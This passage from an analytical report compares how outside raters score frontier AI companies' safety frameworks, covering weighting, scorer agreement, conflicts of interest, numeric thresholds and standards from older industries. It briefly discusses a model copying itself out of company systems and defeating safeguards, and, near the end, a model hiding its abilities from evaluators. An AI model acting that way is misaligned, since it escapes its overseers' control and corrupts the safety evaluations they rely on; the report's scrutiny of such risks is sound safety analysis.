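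There is much less evidence that a rating has changed a framework. Anthropic does not credit a rating in any of the explanations in its change log. It does credit readers' comments for prompting it to clarify the research threshold, so outside criticism can change the text quickly if it identifies a specific ambiguity. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, but that influence came through advice rather than a score.

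In July 2025 Campos said that Google DeepMind scored poorly because it made few solid commitments, but its next framework contained more discretionary wording. Meta added benchmarks after both raters had asked for measurable thresholds, though it left the same gap in biology. It could have been responding to the raters, but it could equally have been responding to the new laws or to more capable models.

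Anthropic's latest revision, version 3.4, includes figures for research and weapons. It took effect on July 8, 2026, the day after Axios covered an FLI index that advised the company to adopt quantitative thresholds. Anthropic is very unlikely to have written the revision in response to that index, although FLI's earlier editions had made the same complaint.

### Revisions that no published edition has scored

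FLI stopped collecting evidence for its July 2026 grades before Anthropic published version 3.4 of its policy, xAI published its June framework and OpenAI announced a rewrite in August. FLI's evidence sheets use version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy because version 3.3, in force from May 26, came too late. SaferAI's paper and METR's latest comparison cover even older frameworks. METR's November review examined whether Anthropic had reached the threshold in version 3.4, but METR doesn't give scores.

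FLI publishes about two editions a year, while Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company also plans a separate framework on how fast AI development should proceed. Neither SaferAI nor FLI has a criterion specifically for that subject.

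## How reliable the scores are

Even an up-to-date score depends on choices the rater makes, such as how much each criterion counts and who does the marking. SaferAI publishes enough of its marks for outsiders to test some of these choices.

### Weights

SaferAI gives its four dimensions equal weight. Within each dimension, Stelling and colleagues weight the criteria by how important they consider each one. The table shows the top five companies' scores under three sets of weights. We calculated these scores ourselves from SaferAI's published dimension scores.

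| Weights | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% for each dimension | 34.3 | 33.3 | 24.3 | 21.3 | 20.5 |
| 40% for risk analysis and evaluation, 20% for each of the others | 31.6 | 32.2 | 23.0 | 22.4 | 20.6 |
| No weight for governance, a third for each of the others | 29.3 | 32.7 | 19.7 | 23.3 | 23.3 |

With equal weights on the four dimensions, Anthropic leads OpenAI by about 34 to 33. OpenAI takes the lead if risk analysis and evaluation, the dimension that covers thresholds, counts for more than about 34%, a moderate weight for someone who mainly cares about thresholds. At 40%, with the other three dimensions at 20% each, Anthropic gets 0.4 × 21 + 0.2 × (26 + 41 + 49) = 31.6, and OpenAI gets 0.4 × 28 + 0.2 × (32 + 38 + 35) = 32.2.

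Other parts of the ranking are much firmer. Only Anthropic and G42 outscore OpenAI on any dimension. OpenAI outscores the other nine companies on all four, so it would stay ahead of them under any weights.

The dimensions also differ in influence, although each counts for a quarter of the score. Governance does more to separate the companies than risk analysis and evaluation, because governance scores run from 7% to 49%, while those for risk analysis and evaluation run only from 5% to 28%. The effect is clearest for G42, which would fall from third place to fifth if governance did not count.

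The top ranks in the other two scored ratings depend less on the weighting. In the Future of Life Institute (FLI) index, Anthropic leads five of the six domains and has the same letter grade as OpenAI in the sixth, so it would come first under almost any domain weights. AI Lab Watch's top three also keep their order if its seven categories count equally, with about 26% for Anthropic, 20% for Google DeepMind and 15% for OpenAI.

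### Agreement between scorers

One SaferAI researcher gave the initial marks for three of the dimensions, and a second did so for governance. Two more then reviewed every mark for sound reasoning and consistency between companies. Stelling and colleagues write that they "iterated until disagreements were minimal".

This process should catch careless errors and cases where two companies got different marks for similar text. But it does not measure how often two people marking the same framework separately would agree, because the reviewers started from someone else's marks. People who see a number first tend to stay close to it. Stelling and colleagues report no measure of agreement from before or after their discussions.

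The percentage of cases in which two scorers agree would not be enough to show reliability, because so many of the marks are close to zero. Suppose that two scorers each give 0% to four-fifths of all cases at random. They would still agree on whether a case deserves 0% in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. If the scorers actually agreed in 84% of cases, halfway between 68% and 100%, kappa would be 0.5. SaferAI could produce such a figure with fairly little effort by asking an outsider to mark a random sample of its 780 pairs of company and criterion without seeing the original marks.

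Small disagreements between scorers could change which company ranks first. If a second scorer gave Anthropic 25% instead of 50% for its policy on halting development, and 10% instead of 25% for quantitative thresholds, Anthropic's overall score would fall by about 1.1 points and OpenAI would lead. Each of these changes is a single step on SaferAI's scale.

The scores may also be hard to compare across dimensions, because a different person gave the first marks for governance. The peer ceiling is much higher for governance than for the other dimensions. SaferAI attributes this to the practices that older industries already have, but a slightly more generous scorer would produce the same pattern. The reviewers checked for consistency between companies, which would not necessarily reveal that one dimension had a more generous scorer than another.

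Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators could disagree. For example, Naver gets 90% for a board-level risk committee, the same as OpenAI. The passage they quote from Naver's framework assigns final decisions to "the board (or the risk management committee)". OpenAI's framework describes what its committee can review, what it can demand from management and when the board may reverse a decision. Another scorer could easily have given Naver 50%. Readers can find such cases by checking the published reasons for the scores, but they would have to repeat much of the work to learn how common such cases are.

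FLI is less open about disagreement because it keeps individual grades confidential. Suppose four reviewers grade a domain and their grades have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, or two steps on the letter scale. The standard error of their average would be 0.3 points (0.6/√4), which is a full step, so a B- and a C+ could differ by chance. FLI could publish the spread of grades in each domain without naming anyone. At AI Lab Watch, one person did all the scoring, so there are no other scores to compare. Agreement between SaferAI and FLI can't make up for this missing information, because FLI drew on evidence that SaferAI had collected.

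### The rubrics of Alaga and colleagues and Titus

Researchers had proposed a way to report such disagreement before SaferAI or FLI published their first ratings. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, set out seven criteria, each graded from A to F:

- effectiveness: whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it (credibility), and whether it would still work if some tests or safeguards failed (robustness);
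- adherence: whether the company can do what it promises (feasibility), whether it makes sure that staff comply (compliance), and whether those staff have enough resources and autonomy (empowerment);
- assurance: whether outsiders can understand the commitments (transparency), and whether independent experts review and audit them (external scrutiny).

Two of the criteria's 21 indicators bear closely on how a company ties thresholds to tests. Under credibility, graders look for a causal account that connects threat models, thresholds and evaluations to an acceptable level of risk. Under transparency, they check whether the company has left out key elements, such as the pass/fail criteria for model evaluations. A grader could therefore judge whether a pass mark is clear separately from whether it is justified. SaferAI has more trouble making this distinction because it mostly scores whether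 a commitment is present.

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply the rubric. In a survey, preferably of more than 20 independent experts, each participant grades every criterion, and the organisers report the average and optionally the variance. In a Delphi study, the experts see each other's anonymised grades and reasons, discuss them in a workshop and may then change their grades. The discussion can resolve misunderstandings, but participants may defer to the most prominent expert. In an audit, the graders see confidential documents and interview staff, which requires the company's cooperation. FLI's method is closest to the survey, but it uses seven reviewers and FLI does not publish the variance.

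They advise against a single overall grade. In their example, a framework gets an F for credibility and robustness, the two criteria for effectiveness, and an A for the other five criteria. On FLI's number scale, it would average 20/7, or about 2.9. That is a B- and higher than any company's overall score in the latest index, yet the framework would probably not keep anyone safe. They suggest multiplying the weighted scores for the three categories instead of averaging them. This solves the problem because a zero for effectiveness makes the total zero. But the weights would not affect any ranking, since they multiply every company's result by the same amount.

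Titus takes a less formal approach in the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* (2024), listing nine criteria but giving no grades. One is that companies define thresholds and quantify them well enough to be held accountable, and another is that they describe their evaluation procedures in detail. Others cover risk tolerance, safeguards, governance and publishing results.

Stelling and colleagues say both sets of criteria were proposed but not applied, and their review of related work, revised in March 2026, lists no later use of either. This is slightly unfair to Titus, whose document proposing the nine criteria also uses them to discuss the first frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues expect frameworks that do well on their own 65 criteria to do well on these two broader sets too, but they have not tested this.

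That discussion shows what a written assessment can add to a score. Titus praised Anthropic's tests for autonomous behaviour, which named specific tasks, but found its tests for misuse much less well defined. Titus also found that one threshold in OpenAI's framework came too late to be useful, however clearly OpenAI had written it. A model counted as Critical for autonomy if, among other things, it could copy itself out of the company's systems. OpenAI promised to reduce the risk from such a model with safeguards, but a model able to escape could defeat them.

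### Conflicts of interest

SaferAI helped write G42's framework and then ranked it third of twelve. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in two footnotes, one to the list of companies and one to the overall results. They don't say there what the help involved, whether G42 paid for it, or whether the people who helped also did the scoring.

Even honest scoring would favour a framework written with advice from the people who set the criteria. G42 does especially well where a company can earn marks by creating a role or process. For example, it gets 90% for a management risk committee, while no other company gets more than 25%. It comes sixth on risk analysis and evaluation, where it gets 10% for quantitative thresholds. One would not expect this pattern if SaferAI had simply been generous to G42, and readers can check the quotations themselves.

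The connection also affects the peer ceiling, which SaferAI uses as evidence that better commitments are feasible. The ceiling includes G42's best marks, so some of that evidence comes from a document that SaferAI helped write. The evidence would be more convincing if SaferAI also published the ceiling without G42.

METR has worked with some of the companies it compares. The Federation of American Scientists says that METR, then called ARC Evals, helped Anthropic write its first policy and tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. METR itself disclosed its work on the policy in a blog post a few days after the policy came out. METR does not score frameworks, so these ties could not have inflated a score. But it drew its list of common elements partly from Anthropic's framework, so it may have been comparing other companies with its own earlier advice. Its later reviews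 of Anthropic's risk reports depend on access that the company grants, although METR has publicly criticised the company's evidence.

FLI campaigns on AI policy. In its two-page summary, it calls the index impartial and, in the next sentence, says that it aims to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Axios quotes FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, as saying in the release that accompanied the grades that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff." An organisation with this message has some interest in low grades. The outside panel limits FLI's influence, but FLI chooses the indicators and prepares the evidence.

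Three of the ten indicators in FLI's information-sharing domain concern a company's relations with FLI or its stance on policy: answering the index's survey, endorsing the 2025 statement on superintelligence, and engaging with AI safety regulation. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, these three would make up 5% of the overall grade. None of them is in the safety frameworks domain, so they should have little effect on how FLI grades thresholds. FLI's views are more likely to make every grade harsher than to favour one company over another.

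### The argument over numbers

SaferAI and FLI want companies to quantify their thresholds. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds for now because the science is immature, and some supporters of quantitative thresholds share its concern. Titus, for example, asks companies to quantify thresholds as far as possible, but warns that developers might complete checklists that soon become obsolete instead of thinking about whether a model is dangerous.

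A more serious problem is that a precise limit on a poor test can mislead. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines what must be true before a low score shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Evaluators must have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm and brought out its full ability. Success on the test must also be necessary for success at the dangerous task. If the model could cause the same harm another way, it can fail the test and still be dangerous.

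In an invented example, two companies each believe there is a 10% chance that their new model is dangerous, and each uses a pass mark of 60%. On both tests, 90% of harmless models score below the mark. Only 2% of dangerous models do so on the first company's test, compared with half on the second's. If both companies' models score below the mark, the chance of danger falls to about 0.25% for the first company and about 6% for the second. A rater who only checks whether the pass mark is a number would give both companies the same credit.

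Barnett and Thiergart point out that early warning tests also depend on the tested ability appearing well before the dangerous one, early enough for the company to notice and stop. Magic relies on such a gap when it uses a programming benchmark to decide when to start testing for dangerous abilities. Barnett and Thiergart think that models probably learn basic programming before more dangerous kinds, but that no one can yet prove such an order rigorously.

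Vaguely worded thresholds have all of these problems too. A company that decides case by case whether its model gives "meaningful uplift" still relies on tests, threat models and elicitation, and outsiders are less likely to find flaws in them. Titus notes that safeguards are expensive, so a company has a reason to interpret an ambiguous threshold in its own favour. Critics needed xAI's published biology limit and its description of the test to show that the limit measures refusals instead of ability.

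The reply is stronger, but it supports checkable thresholds more than numerical ones. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts, with development halted if the justification is inadequate. Raters could likewise give full credit for a pass mark only if the company also argues that the test is valid. SaferAI scores the justification for thresholds under a separate criterion, so a company can currently get credit for a number without such an argument.

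### Standards from other industries

SaferAI took its criteria largely from industries that have managed risk for much longer than AI developers have. Two studies led by Oxford researchers help readers judge whether this is fair. Neither is fully independent of the raters, because SaferAI staff co-wrote both and Robert Trager, a member of FLI's panel, co-wrote the second.

AI companies set thresholds for capabilities, whereas some other industries set numerical limits on risk. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies' frameworks with international risk management standards and gives aviation as an example of a numerical limit. Failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*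 (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

It would be unfair to expect AI companies to demonstrate probabilities like these now. SaferAI's example of an ideal risk tolerance is a less than 1% chance per year of an event. By a standard statistical rule, showing this from experience alone would take about 300 years without the event. Aviation engineers can instead estimate risk from the measured failure rates of parts, but an AI company has to estimate how attackers would behave and how much a new model would help them. In the 2026 paper, Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of frontier AI.

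The older standards also fit general-purpose models badly. They usually start from a product's intended use, and a general-purpose model has no single use. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviews its standards every five years, while AI companies revise their frameworks far more often. In the 2025 comparison, Ziosi and colleagues found that some frameworks go further than the standards, for instance by using early indicators to trigger deeper testing and giving models extra tools during evaluations. SaferAI has a criterion for elicitation, so it does not judge companies only by what older industries do.

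Many of the older requirements need no accident statistics, so AI developers' frameworks can fairly be compared with them. The ISO standard for medical devices lets a manufacturer reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically examining how differences between the devices could affect the danger. G42 and Anthropic also judge some models by comparing them with others, and either company could explain how the models differ and why the comparison still holds. Companies could also justify where they set a threshold and whether they express it in words or numbers, as Ziosi and colleagues recommend for future AI standards.

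SaferAI also criticises measuring risk against what already exists, but practice elsewhere gives this habit some support. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as current ones. In the 2026 paper, Ziosi and colleagues note that AI companies each choose their own baseline, and that these baselines include competitors' latest models. A relative standard is reasonable if the baseline is stable and already acceptably safe, but it is not clear that frontier AI meets either condition.

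Other critics think standards from older industries may not be demanding enough. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that AI companies fall short of what mature fields expect, even though the worst accident in those fields is far less severe than human extinction. It also points out that the systems those fields assess cannot actively undermine the assessment. An advanced AI model might hide what it can do, so a company could meet every requirement borrowed from aviation and still fail to detect a dangerous model.
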